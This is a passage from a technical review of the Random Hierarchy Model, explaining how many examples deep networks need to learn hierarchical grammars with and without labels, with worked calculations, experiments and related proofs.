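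Random rules almost never produce this hard case unless there are very few symbols. With s = 2 and m = v, a random assignment of rules at one level is balanced with probability 1/3 for two symbols, 1/140 for three, and about one in 10³² for eight. Choosing the rules at random is therefore a substantive assumption about the data. It makes parts correlate with classes and sets the strength of those correlations, which could be stronger or weaker in real images and text.

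### What the simplifications buy and what they discard

Because the tree is fixed, the boundaries of every unit are known in advance, and finding the hidden symbols takes only a lookup table. In real sentences, finding the boundaries is much of the work of parsing. The fixed tree also lets researchers build a convolutional network whose layers line up with the levels. The RHM also excludes recursion, because each level has its own vocabulary and a symbol can occur on only one level. An English noun phrase can be the subject of a sentence, sit inside a verb phrase or contain another noun phrase, as in "the dog on the sofa".

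The RHM's rules are all equally frequent, so all strings of a class are equally likely and a few parameters describe the whole dataset. In real text, word frequencies are very unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law in a word's frequency rank. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that if the rules had unequal frequencies, the RHM could have several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one.

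The Random Hierarchy Model has no ambiguity or noise, so the string fully determines the label and perfect accuracy is possible. In English, by contrast, "duck" can be a noun or a verb, and a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which. People can still recognise what is in a photograph when it contains blur and hidden objects, but in the hand-worked grammar, changing any one token changes the class.

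The RHM uses discrete symbols, which makes exact counting possible. The network receives each token as a list of v numbers, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so any two distinct tokens are equally different. In images, pixels vary continuously, and two edges at slightly different angles resemble each other more than either resembles a patch of sky. The RHM lacks this graded similarity, and it also lacks the small deformations that leave a photographed object recognisable.

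Like any context-free grammar, the RHM excludes context dependence, which is probably its largest omission as a model of language. This exclusion keeps the statistics of synonyms identical and belief propagation exact. In English, however, speakers say "strong tea" but rarely "powerful tea", although the two adjectives are often interchangeable elsewhere. The dependent noun phrases in Nakaishi and colleagues' corpora are another example of context dependence.

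Later versions of the model relax its assumptions of a fixed tree, equal frequencies and no ambiguity. Korchinski and colleagues list recursion and context-dependent rules among the extensions still needed.

### Where the model came from

Korchinski and colleagues trace the RHM's regular tree and its random rules to separate lines of work. The tree goes back to Mossel's *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (2016), which borrowed a model from evolutionary biology. In Mossel's model, each node of a regular tree holds a string of letters, such as a DNA sequence. Each child copies each of its parent's letters with probability λ and otherwise draws a random one. The leaves are separate data points, such as species, so this tree relates different data points, whereas the RHM's tree relates the parts of a single data point.

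Mossel's task is to label all the leaves when only some labels are known. He proved that depth can be essential for it. Suppose each node has four children, λ is 0.4, and the alphabet is large enough. If the strings are long enough, an algorithm that rebuilds the tree level by level can label the leaves of every class whose examples are suitably spread. An algorithm that uses the labelled data only through statistics on a few letters at a time may do barely better than guessing. Mossel chose regular trees for simplicity and said his models were not suitable for images or language.

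The earlier model closest to the RHM comes from *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018). A label generates a small "semantic image" whose pixels stand for things such as sky or grass. Each pixel then expands into a patch of lower-level symbols, such as edges and corners, and the process repeats until the last step produces real-valued pixels. The proof assumes that each symbol's patch is drawn uniformly from that symbol's own set, that all sets have the same size, and that no two sets overlap. The RHM has the same three properties.

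The two models differ in where the correlations come from. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz assume that each symbol has a pattern of correlation with the label across the positions of the image, and that these patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Their algorithm uses the patterns to cluster patches, one layer at a time. In the RHM, the correlations follow from the random draw, so researchers can calculate their typical size.

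On CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, the clustering algorithm performed about as well as a convolutional network without the usual refinements. This is weak evidence that photographs fit the model, since Malach and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that their assumptions clearly do not hold for real data.

The random rules come from *Random Language Model* (DeGiuli, 2018), which studies grammars as physicists study disordered materials, by asking how a typical one behaves. In this model, a hidden symbol becomes either two hidden symbols or one visible token, and the trees vary in size and shape. Every rule of these two forms is allowed, but each has a random weight. A parameter that acts like a temperature controls how much the weights differ. At high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and the sentences look like noise. DeGiuli simulated about 7,200 grammars and found that structure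 appears as the temperature falls.

Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026) have since shown in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* that this change is a series of transitions. They multiply the temperature by the logarithm of the number of hidden symbols and let the number of symbols grow without limit. When the product falls below 1, two children of the same parent become correlated, but all symbols remain equally common. Below 1/2, some symbols become more common than others. Below 1/8, the grammar freezes, which means it repeatedly uses relatively few rules.

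DeGiuli's grammars allow recursion and ambiguity, and their uneven rule weights bring them closer to real language than the RHM is. But they are much harder to analyse as a learning problem, because the same sentence can have many derivations. The RHM also draws its rules at random, but gives each possible rule a probability of either 1/m or zero.

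## How deep networks recover the hidden levels from class labels

Cagnetta and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn the Random Hierarchy Model when it receives only strings and their class labels, not the hidden symbols. A network that learns from a small sample to classify new strings must therefore have found some substitute for those symbols.

### Shallow, deep and lazy networks

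For each experiment, the researchers drew a grammar, sampled P different strings from it, trained a network until it fitted them almost perfectly, and measured its errors on other strings from the same grammar. They made every network wide enough that adding units no longer improved its accuracy, so a shortage of units cannot explain the failures.

The first networks tested had two layers, with every hidden unit receiving every token. The grammars had two levels, and each rule replaced a symbol with a pair of symbols (s = 2). The numbers of classes, rules per symbol and symbols were equal (n_c = m = v), so each grammar could produce v⁴ strings of four tokens. The training set needed to reduce the error to 70% of that of random guessing grew in proportion to v⁴, so these networks needed a constant share of all the data that the grammar could produce.

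Deep convolutional networks needed far fewer examples. Their layout matched the tree, with each layer combining s neighbouring symbols, plus a final layer for the output. As P increased, the error stayed close to that of guessing and then fell steeply. Cagnetta and colleagues define the sample complexity P* as the smallest training set that brings the error below a tenth of the guessing level, and find that

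P* ≈ n_c m^L.

The number of examples needed does not depend on the vocabulary size. Since the input length is d = s^L, the factor m^L equals d^(ln m / ln s), so the number of examples grows as a power of the length rather than exponentially. The exponent can still be large. With s = 2 and eight rules per symbol, it is 3, so doubling the length requires eight times as many examples. With 64 rules per symbol, it is 6.

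A convolutional network with this layout has the boundaries of the tree built in. Without them, deep fully connected networks needed roughly s^L times as many examples, whether they had just enough layers or several more. The number of examples still grows only as a power of the input length. The table applies these estimates to grammars with s = 2 and eight classes, symbols and rules.

| Levels | Tokens | Deep convolutional, n_c m^L | Deep fully connected, with the extra s^L | All possible strings |
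|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 524,288 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Deep networks need somewhat fewer examples than shallow ones when the grammar has two levels, and far fewer when it has four. But Cagnetta and colleagues tested two-layer networks only on grammars with two levels, where deep networks need about v³ examples and shallow ones need a fixed fraction of v⁴. It is plausible that the number of examples shallow networks need grows exponentially with string length, but this is extrapolated from four-token strings.

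Depth alone is not enough to recover the hidden levels. With a certain scaling of the parameters, a very wide network trains in the "lazy regime", where each parameter barely changes and the hidden layers' features stay as they were at random initialization. In the limit of infinite width, such a network is equivalent to a kernel method, which uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues trained the kernel that corresponds to their tree-shaped convolutional network, again on grammars with two levels. With few examples, the kernel did as well as the ordinary network. With more examples, the ordinary network's error fell towards zero, but the kernel's error remained substantial even when the training set contained nearly every possible string.

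A fixed kernel can exploit a correlation between one patch of the input and the label, just as an ordinary network can, which would explain why the two agree early on. But the kernel cannot turn the patches into new features and then exploit correlations among those features. Both had the same architecture, so the ordinary network's advantage must come from changing its features.

### Why the threshold is n_c m^L

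A learner can find synonyms by counting how often each patch of s tokens occurs with each class. The formula gives the number of examples the learner needs to tell real differences in frequency from accidental ones. Cagnetta and colleagues call the real differences the signal and the accidental ones the noise.

Consider the three-level grammar in the table, and the first pair of tokens in each string. Two choices of rule lead from the class to the hidden symbol directly above that pair. Each choice has eight options, which makes 64 routes, and each route ends at one of eight hidden symbols. A given symbol is therefore at the end of eight routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from one class to another, with a standard deviation of about √8. Relative to the average, the signal is

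√8 / 8 = 8^(−1/2) ≈ 0.35.

If a pair were equally common in all eight classes, each class would account for 12.5% of its occurrences. With a signal of this size, the true share for a particular class is typically between 8% and 17%.

The noise depends on the size of the training set. There are 64 possible pairs and eight classes, so a given pair occurs in first position together with a given class in about P/512 of the examples. A count with an average of n fluctuates by about √n, which gives a relative noise of

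(P/512)^(−1/2).

With 512 examples, each combination appears once on average, and the noise is as large as the count. At P = 4,096, the expected count is eight and the noise relative to the count is 8^(−1/2), the same size as the signal. With 32,768 examples, the relative noise falls to 0.125, and the differences between classes are clear. The crossover at 4,096 examples is 1/4,096 of the 16,777,216 strings that the grammar can produce.

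For general parameters, the number of routes to each hidden symbol is m^(L−1)/v, and the expected count is P/(n_c m v). Setting signal equal to noise gives

(m^(L−1)/v)^(−1/2) = (P/(n_c m v))^(−1/2), and hence P = n_c m^L.

The number of examples needed does not depend on the vocabulary size, because two effects cancel. A larger vocabulary makes each patch rarer, which increases the noise, but it also leaves fewer routes to each hidden symbol, which makes the classes differ more. Each additional level multiplies the number of routes by m, which weakens the signal, so the learner needs m times as many examples.

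This derivation treats the routes as independent, although they are slightly dependent because the grammar assigns each string only once and many routes share rules. A longer calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues accounts for these dependencies and gives the same threshold when m and n_c are large. Counting single tokens instead of pairs also gives the same threshold. In the worked grammar, a token's signal is only 1/8, but tokens are more common than pairs, so the noise is lower too, and signal and noise are again equal at 4,096 examples. This type of argument determines how the threshold scales but does not reliably give the constant factor, so it is a little surprising that the measured thresholds are close to n_c m^L itself.

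A learner could, however, find the synonyms from fewer than n_c m^L examples by comparing two patches on all n_c class frequencies at once instead of one at a time. Adding up the n_c differences multiplies the signal by n_c but the random part of the noise by only √n_c. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that clustering patches this way needs about √n_c m^L examples, or 1,448 in the worked grammar. They tested this prediction on three-level grammars with a procedure that works one layer at a time, alternating a single gradient step with a standard clustering algorithm, and the results fitted √n_c m^L better than n_c m^L. It is an open question whether ordinary training of all the layers together could succeed with so few examples.

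### How a gradient step groups synonyms

Counting explains when the information becomes available. A network does not keep a table of counts, but Cagnetta and colleagues show that gradient descent computes something equivalent. They simplify the problem to a one-hidden-layer network that receives only the first patch μ of each string. The input has a separate position for every possible patch, so any two different patches start with nothing in common. Every hidden unit initially responds the same way to every patch and connects to the classes through fixed random weights, where a(h, α) is the weight from hidden unit h to class α.

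Before training, the network gives each class the same probability, 1/n_c. An example of class α therefore pushes the output for α up by 1 − 1/n_c and every other output down by 1/n_c. Adding these pushes over the training set gives the change in unit h's response to the patch μ after one gradient step:

Δf_h(μ) = Σ_α a(h, α) · [N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P)].

N(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α that start with μ, and N(μ) is the number across all classes. The expression in brackets is how much more often μ occurs with class α than it would if all classes were alike. It is the signal from the counting argument, plus noise.

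Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and 1,000 examples. The pair xx occurs 60 times with A and 40 times with B. Relative to an even split, these counts differ by +0.01 and −0.01 as fractions of all examples. In one training step, a hidden unit with weights of 0.5 to A and −1 to B changes its response to xx by 0.5 × 0.01 + (−1) × (−0.01) = 0.015. The synonym yy has the same true frequencies as xx but happens to occur 58 and 42 times, so the unit's response to it changes by 0.012. The pair xy has a different parent and occurs 35 and 65 times, so the response to it changes by −0.0225. After this step, the unit responds similarly to xx and yy but quite differently to xy. With more examples, the counts for xx and yy approach the same proportions, and the difference between the unit's responses to them disappears.

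The hidden units have different random weights, but the same bracketed numbers enter every unit. Synonyms therefore produce the same pattern of activity across the layer, and there are only as many distinct patterns as there are hidden symbols above the patch. The experiments confirm that this happens in the simplified network at about n_c m^L examples, for various depths, vocabularies and numbers of classes.

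In this setting, applying the same filter at every position does not reduce the number of examples a convolutional network needs. The network can pool counts across the s^(L−1) patches, but the class differences vary from position to position, so averaging shrinks them by the same factor as the noise.

The argument covers one training step, one layer and one level of the tree. It makes the mechanism credible for the bottom layer of a deep network, where the first grouping has to happen, but it leaves out how layers interact when they train at the same time.

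### Synonymic sensitivity

To find out whether full-sized deep networks also group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a layer's representation changes when synonyms are exchanged. Let f_k(x) be the activity of layer k for input x. Let x′ be the same input after every string of s symbols on level ℓ has been swapped for one of its synonyms, chosen at random, and let y be an unrelated input. The synonymic sensitivity is

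S(k, ℓ) = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖².

A value of 1 means swapping synonyms changes the representation as much as replacing the entire input. A value of 0 means the layer responds identically to all synonyms, as it would if it represented only their parents. Swaps at higher levels also change the visible tokens below, often all of them, so a low value for these swaps cannot come from a superficial resemblance between the inputs.

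The bottom layer of an ordinary network cannot become completely insensitive to synonym swaps, because it can only take weighted sums of the tokens before applying its non-linearity. In the grammar with eight symbols and eight rules, a unit would have to satisfy 56 conditions with the 16 weights it applies to a pair in order to respond equally to all synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore measured the second layer's sensitivity to swaps of token pairs. It started high and dropped as the training-set size P grew, with the drop at a different P for each grammar. When they divided P by n_c m^L, the curves for the different grammars coincided. The networks became insensitive to synonyms at the same training-set size at which they began to classify new strings correctly.

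For the three-level grammar, they measured how sensitive each layer was to swaps at each level. Swaps of token pairs stopped mattering from the second layer upwards, swaps one level higher from the third layer, and swaps at the top level in the fourth, which is the output. The layers therefore matched the levels of the tree in order. However, all these sensitivities dropped sharply at the same training set size P, rather than at a different P for each level.

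The law suggests that the bottom level is the bottleneck. Once a network has replaced each pair of tokens with a stand-in for its parent, the remaining grammar has one level fewer. Learning that grammar from scratch would take n_c m² = 512 examples, and the level above it would take only 64. A training set of 4,096 strings is large enough for both, so a network that has learned the bottom level can learn the higher ones from the same data. Networks that learn without labels have a different sequence of thresholds, which the next section describes.

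These measurements are stronger evidence of a hierarchical representation than a probe would be, because they show that the layers discard the differences between synonyms, while a probe would show only that the layers contain information about the parents. But the measurements are hard to repeat on photographs because nobody has a list of interchangeable parts for them.

### What happens without the correlations

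So far, the evidence that networks rely on correlations between patches and labels is that two thresholds coincide. The uncorrelated version of the model, in which no single patch helps predict the label, tests this more directly.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained tree-shaped convolutional networks on uncorrelated grammars with two and three levels. With more than two symbols per level, the networks' error stayed close to chance even when the training set contained over 90% of all possible strings.

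The formula for the gradient step explains this. If a patch μ is equally common in every class, then apart from sampling noise, N(μ, α) equals N(μ)/n_c and the bracket is zero. The step then doesn't move the hidden units in any consistent direction, so it doesn't make their responses to synonyms more alike than their responses to other patches. Without shared responses to synonyms to represent the first hidden symbols, the network can't build the next level.

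Gradient-based training is also known to fail on parity, the two-symbol case of the uncorrelated model, when strings are long. The difficulty lies in the learning method, since the examples contain enough information to solve the task. An algorithm that treats each example as a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, can find which tokens a parity depends on from roughly as many examples as there are tokens.

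Trainable features and a matching architecture are therefore not enough unless the low-level parts carry some information about the label on their own. Photographs seem to meet this condition, since a patch of fur makes "dog" more likely than "car", but this does not show that a tree-structured hierarchy is the reason.

### What mathematicians have proved

The counting argument and the gradient step are calculations about simplified cases, and the law for deep networks began as an experimental finding. Ren and colleagues have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from about m^L examples. They train it with gradient descent, one layer at a time from the bottom:

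1. The bottom layer learns to predict the class from the first patch alone. It cannot do this well, but it learns the probability of each class given that patch.
2. Synonyms have the same list of class probabilities. The layer therefore gives them nearly the same output, which serves as a stand-in for their parent.
3. A fixed set of random waves, sines and cosines of these outputs, turns similar lists into nearly identical codes and different lists into nearly perpendicular ones. This replaces the clustering step in earlier algorithms, such as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's.
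4. The next layer receives these codes as its input and learns to predict the class from the first patch on its own level. The process continues until a patch covers the whole string.

Ren and colleagues show that small errors in the bottom layer need not grow on the way up, because the precision required of a layer depends only logarithmically on the precision required of the layer above. The number of examples used for each layer is proportional to m raised to that layer's distance from the label. With m = 8 and three levels, the bottom layer uses eight times as many examples as the middle one and 64 times as many as the top one, so it accounts for most of the total. This agrees with the finding that all levels become learnable at the same number of training examples, P.

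The proof assumes that each string has only one possible parent, that every permitted patch occurs reasonably often, and that patches with different parents have measurably different class probabilities. The last assumption excludes parity and the uncorrelated model. Ren and colleagues prove that random rules, though not required, satisfy these assumptions with high probability if the rules are drawn so that the first token of each patch stays evenly distributed, and if m, v and s grow slowly with input length.

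The bound concerns very long inputs. Its other factors, including v²m², become negligible compared with m^L only as the tree gets deep. In the three-level grammar, v²m² is 4,096, as large as the threshold that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, so the theorem does not explain why the simple formula is so accurate for small trees. It also leaves half of the original conjecture unproved, namely that shallow networks need exponentially many examples.

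Ren and colleagues train each layer separately on fresh examples, use only the first patch until they reach the top, and bypass the layers that are still untrained. Each stage is then a standard regression problem with a single best solution, which makes the proof possible. This differs from ordinary practice, where engineers train all layers together on the same examples and use every part of the input. The network's layout must also match the tree, and Ren and colleagues leave the case of an unknown tree to future work.

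Daniely's proof does not require the learner to know which labels depend on which, but it relies on examples that carry simple labels as well as complex ones. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and each of the others is an easy function of simpler labels. "Easy" means that a polynomial of limited degree is positive when the label applies and negative when it does not.

The network is a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. The first layer learns the simplest labels. Its predictions have the right sign but may be weak, such as 0.5 where the label is 1. The next level of labels may not be a simple function of such weak predictions, so the following layers strengthen them. A layer can, for example, approximate the function 1.5x − 0.5x³, which raises 0.5 to 0.69 and, applied again, to 0.87. After enough layers, the predictions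 are close to the true labels, and the network can learn the next level.

In Daniely's model, the number of levels can grow as a power of the input size, so its hierarchies can be far deeper than the trees in the Random Hierarchy Model, where the number of levels is only the logarithm of the input length. But the theorem does not show how a network discovers hidden levels, because the labels reveal them. A network trained this way on the Random Hierarchy Model would receive every hidden symbol along with the class.

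Daniely argues that people do supply such labels, since the internet contains descriptions of images and texts at every degree of detail. To make this precise, Daniely models a teacher's brain as a circuit and the extra labels as majority votes among randomly chosen units of that circuit. With enough of these labels, a learnable hierarchy exists with high probability. This shows that the idea is coherent, but Daniely leaves testing whether real labels form such a hierarchy to future work.

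Besides training layer by layer, Daniely's procedure keeps each layer's inner weights at their random starting values and uses an unusual error measure that becomes infinite if a prediction has the wrong sign. Daniely notes that some efficient algorithm can learn these hierarchies when each example has only one label, as is usual in practice, but no one has proved that gradient descent on a neural network can.

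### Learning without backpropagation

Both proofs assume the network is trained one layer at a time, which raises the question of whether learning the hierarchy requires backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient in a deep network, passes the output error backwards through the same connections that carried the signal forwards. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this and have proposed local rules, in which each connection changes according to nearby information.

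*Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data* (Delrocq, Zihan and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of local learning rules on the Random Hierarchy Model. One family sends the error from the output directly to every layer. The other gives each layer its own objective, such as producing similar representations for related inputs, and uses no error from the output.

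All the direct-feedback rules failed. Delrocq and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a feature of backpropagation that they call masking. Many hidden units are inactive for a given input, and backpropagation sends no error through an inactive unit, so the correction that reaches a lower layer depends on which units the input activated. Direct feedback lacks this dependence. In its best-known form, direct feedback alignment, the error travels through fixed random connections that are the same for every input. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* reports that direct feedback alignment also fails on deep convolutional networks in general, so the weakness is not limited to artificial grammars.

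The learning rules with a separate objective for each layer succeeded and needed no more data than supervised backpropagation. Passing errors down from the label is therefore probably not the only way to recover the hierarchy. This result also agrees with the layer-by-layer proofs, in which the lower layers become useful before the higher ones have learned anything.

However, results on other benchmarks differ, which is a reason for caution. According to *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* (2026), local rules that use labels come close to backpropagation on some standard benchmarks, while local rules without labels lag further behind. On the Random Hierarchy Model, the label-free rules did well and the direct-feedback rules did badly. Either the grammar isolates a difficulty that those benchmarks do not test, or it lacks something that makes those benchmarks hard for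 label-free rules.

### An estimate for photographs

Cagnetta and colleagues also apply their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Taking three levels and five to fifteen synonyms per symbol as reasonable values, they get between 10 × 5³ = 1,250 and 10 × 15³ = 33,750 examples. They find that this range agrees in order of magnitude with the learning curve of ResNet-18, a widely used residual network.

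The agreement is weak evidence that photographs resemble the model, because nobody measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and the estimated number of examples depends heavily on both. The same range of synonyms gives 250 to 2,250 examples with two levels and 6,250 to 506,250 with four. Networks were already known to learn CIFAR-10 from its 50,000 training images, so almost any successful outcome would have fitted some reasonable choice of values.

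A stronger test would measure the number of levels and synonyms independently before looking at the learning curve. Another would identify interchangeable parts in real data and check whether a network becomes insensitive to swapping them at the training-set size where its accuracy improves. Cagnetta and colleagues propose the second test for language models, and synonyms are easier to find in text than in photographs.

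## How networks learn the hierarchy without labels

Most images and text come without class labels, so engineers usually train large models to predict a missing or next token from the tokens around it. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the predicted token is at the bottom of the tree, so the hidden symbols just above the visible tokens are the easiest to learn and those near the root are the hardest. Training on class labels reverses this order, because the label is at the root.

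The earlier grammar, with eight symbols and eight rules per symbol that each produce a pair, allows every string, so a network cannot learn its rules from unlabelled data. A better example is a grammar that produces triples (s = 3) over five levels (L = 5), again with eight classes, eight symbols and eight rules per symbol. Its strings have 243 tokens, and each level allows 64 of the 512 possible triples, so the permitted fraction f is 1/8.

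### Why correlation weakens with distance in the tree

One token helps to predict another if the two are correlated. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, measure the correlation between the tokens at positions i and j as

C(μ, ν) = P(Xᵢ = μ, Xⱼ = ν) − P(Xᵢ = μ) · P(Xⱼ = ν),

which is zero for all values μ and ν if the tokens are independent. For two tokens whose nearest common ancestor is on level ℓ, they calculate that its typical size across random grammars is about

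√[(1 − f) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))].

Moving the common ancestor up one level adds one rule to each of the two branches below it. Each added rule is a random choice among m strings and weakens the correlation by a factor of √m, so the two weaken it by a factor of m. The correlation therefore follows a power law in the distance along the string, as in Lin and Tegmark's argument, but here it falls in steps.

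The learner has to estimate these correlations from P examples. The frequency of a given pair of tokens then has an error of about 1/√(v²P), so the correlation becomes detectable only when P exceeds roughly

v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f).

Apart from the factor 1/(1 − f), this is the number of ways to choose the ancestor (v), its rule (m) and the rules on the two branches (m² for each of the ℓ − 1 levels below). In the example grammar, about 64 examples are enough to detect the correlations within a triple. Detecting correlations between tokens that share only a grandparent takes about 4,096 examples, and between tokens whose common ancestor is one level higher, about 262,144. A small training set therefore has the same effect as a short context, because even though the distant tokens are in the input, the data is too noisy to show how they relate to the missing one.

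### Why the levels become learnable in order

There are far too many contexts for a learner to memorise which token goes with each one. The example grammar can produce 32,768 different strings of nine tokens from the symbols on level 2, and about 4 × 10¹² strings of 27 tokens from those on level 3. The task is much smaller if the hidden symbols are known, because the missing token then depends only on its own two siblings, its parent's two siblings, and so on up the tree, a total of 10 symbols instead of 242 tokens.

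A network can again find the hidden symbols by grouping synonyms, the eight triples that the same parent can produce. A triple is connected to the rest of the string only through its parent, so synonyms have the same correlation with any token outside the triple. The network can therefore identify synonyms by comparing these correlations. Word2vec uses the same idea when it gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

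Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculate how much data a model needs to learn each level. They study diffusion models, which a later section covers, but the calculation applies to missing tokens in general. Suppose a learner has already identified the symbols on level ℓ − 1 and now has to group strings of s of these symbols by their parent on level ℓ.

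1. The closest visible tokens that can help are those below a sibling of that parent. Their common ancestor with the string is on level ℓ + 1.
2. The typical correlation between the string and one of these tokens is about 1/√(v³ m^(ℓ+3)), ignoring the factor that depends on f.
3. The grammar allows vm different strings of s symbols, and there are v tokens, so a given combination has a probability of about 1/(v²m). With P examples, its measured frequency has an error of about 1/√(v²mP).
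4. The correlation and the error are equal when P = v m^(ℓ+2).

The result again comes from counting choices: v for the common ancestor, m for its rule, m for the rule that produced the string, and m for each of the ℓ rules that lead down to the token. The table applies the result to the example grammar. The middle column shows how much the frequency of a typical combination of string and token differs from what it would be if the two were independent.

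| Hidden level | Typical difference | Examples needed, v m^(ℓ+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 4,096 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 32,768 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 262,144 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2,097,152 |

Each level needs m times as many examples as the one below it. Without labels, a learner can recover levels only up to L − 1, so it needs v m^(L+1) examples in total.

The calculation for level 2 works only if the learner has already learned level 1. Otherwise, each level-2 symbol appears as 4,096 different strings of nine tokens, most of them too rare to measure. Once the learner replaces each triple of tokens with its parent, the same symbol appears as eight triples of level-1 symbols.

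Favero and colleagues tested the prediction on two-level grammars. Both a diffusion model and an algorithm that clusters strings by their measured correlations needed a number of examples proportional to m^(L+1). They also showed that when a linear network learns to predict a token from the neighbouring string, one gradient step aligns its weights with the measured correlations. As with class labels, this makes the mechanism credible for a single step, but Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that nobody has proved that a deep network trained in the usual way follows it.

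### Learning curves that fall in steps

If a network learns the levels one after another, its error should fall in steps as the training set grows. Cagnetta and Wyart tested this with three-layer transformers that predicted the last token of an eight-token string from the first seven. The grammar had three levels, 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, and each rule replaced a symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability.

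The theory predicts the height of each step from the number of tokens that remain possible. Without any context, all 32 are possible. The token's sibling alone reduces this to about 8.7 on average, the last three tokens to 3.1, and all seven to 1.7. The theory predicts these three improvements at training-set sizes of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million. The measured loss fell in steps, in good qualitative agreement with these predictions. With a shorter context, the network's loss followed the same curve at first and then stopped falling, so the later improvements must come from the more distant tokens.

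The researchers also examined the representations of convolutional networks trained on a four-level grammar. They compared the effects of replacing a hidden symbol with a random one and of keeping the symbol but choosing a new rule for it, which changes the tokens below. As the training set grew, certain representations stopped responding to a new rule but still responded to a new symbol. This happened first for low-level symbols and later for higher ones, near the training-set sizes at which the loss fell. The networks were therefore representing the hidden symbols and discarding the choice of synonym, one level at a time. Networks trained on class labels, by contrast, became insensitive to synonyms on all levels at about the same training-set size.

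The theory did not predict two features of the convolutional networks' learning curves. The number of examples needed to reach the first step grew in proportion to the context length. The third step came earlier than predicted, which suggested that convolutional networks could use something that transformers could not.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) attribute the early third step to weight sharing, the use of the same filters at every position. In last-token prediction, the string of s tokens next to the final one has the strongest correlation with the missing token, so that string's parent is the easiest to identify. Identifying it takes about v m³ examples. The same rules apply everywhere in the sequence, so a network with shared filters can immediately identify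 all the other level-1 symbols. It can then correlate the last token with those symbols, which gives the threshold of v m^(ℓ+2) for level ℓ.

Without weight sharing, the network has to relearn the rules at each position from that position's own correlation with the last token. These correlations weaken with distance, and the threshold becomes v m^(2ℓ+1). The two formulas agree for level 1, but for level 4 of the example grammar they give about two million examples with weight sharing and about a billion without.

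The experiments used four-level grammars in which each rule expands a symbol into a pair, and the networks received new strings at every training step. Convolutional networks matched to the tree followed the faster scaling law, and transformers followed the slower one. With 16 symbols and four rules per symbol, each additional level a network learns reduces the excess loss, meaning the loss above the best achievable value for long strings, by a factor of about four. For that improvement, a transformer needs 16 times as much data and a convolutional network needs only four times as much. Because the two architectures had been trained with different optimisers, the researchers also trained a transformer with the convolutional network's optimiser. It learned more slowly than with its original optimiser, but its loss fell at the same rate with additional data.

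Convolutional networks also have locality, since each unit combines only neighbouring inputs. To separate this from weight sharing, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues trained locally connected networks, which have the same layout but separate filters for each position. These networks matched the convolutional ones for the first two steps, then fell behind, and their curve had the same shape as the transformer's up to a constant factor in the number of training steps. The faster law therefore comes mainly from weight sharing, and locality changes the number of training steps by at most a constant factor.

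Weight sharing gave no such advantage when networks learned from class labels, because every patch of the input is equally far from the root and no position is easier than the others. When the target is the last token, a network with shared weights can learn a rule where the signal is strong and apply it where it is weak.

The comparison gives convolutional networks two advantages they would not have on real language. Their windows line up exactly with the tree, and the transformers are trained on only one position per string. When Korchinski and colleagues hid tokens at random positions instead, a transformer's sample complexity on a four-level grammar followed v m^(L+1), the faster law. Hiding tokens throughout the string probably gives every region a nearby target, so the network no longer has to learn distant symbols from the last token alone. Language models also learn from every position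 in a text, so the slower law may not apply to them.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Learning from tokens takes more data as the tree gets deeper, because the prediction targets stay at the bottom while the hidden symbols get further away. Korchinski and colleagues study networks that avoid this by predicting their own internal representations, called latents. Several existing methods do this, including data2vec and the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Part of the motivation is that leading language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as a child encounters before reaching adult-level competence.

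To show how such learning could work, they designed an algorithm called iterative latent clustering. It can be followed by hand on a small grammar with two levels, pairs, and three symbols per level:

- A → ab or cc
- B → ac or bb
- C → ba or ca
- a → xx or yz
- b → xy or zx
- c → yy or zz

The algorithm receives only strings of x, y and z. It first records how often each token occurs at a fixed position in a neighbouring pair, given the current pair. The two pairs must share a grandparent, and Korchinski and colleagues call them cousins. The resulting list of probabilities is the pair's context vector. For the first pair in a string of this grammar, the probabilities of the third token are:

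| First pair | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx or yz | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| xy or zx | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| yy or zz | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Synonyms have identical context vectors, and pairs with different parents have different ones. With a finite sample, the measured vectors scatter around these values. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the context vector of every string of s symbols that occurs in the data.
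2. Cluster the context vectors into v groups.
3. Replace each string of s symbols with the label of its group. In the small grammar, yzzx becomes ab, although the algorithm may give the symbols other names.
4. Repeat the procedure with the labels in place of tokens.

Learning without labels stops one level below the root. In the small grammar, the six pairs ab, cc, ac, bb, ba and ca are equally common, and each pair spans the whole string, so nothing indicates that ab and cc belong to the same class. On the order of vm labelled examples are then enough to learn the classes.

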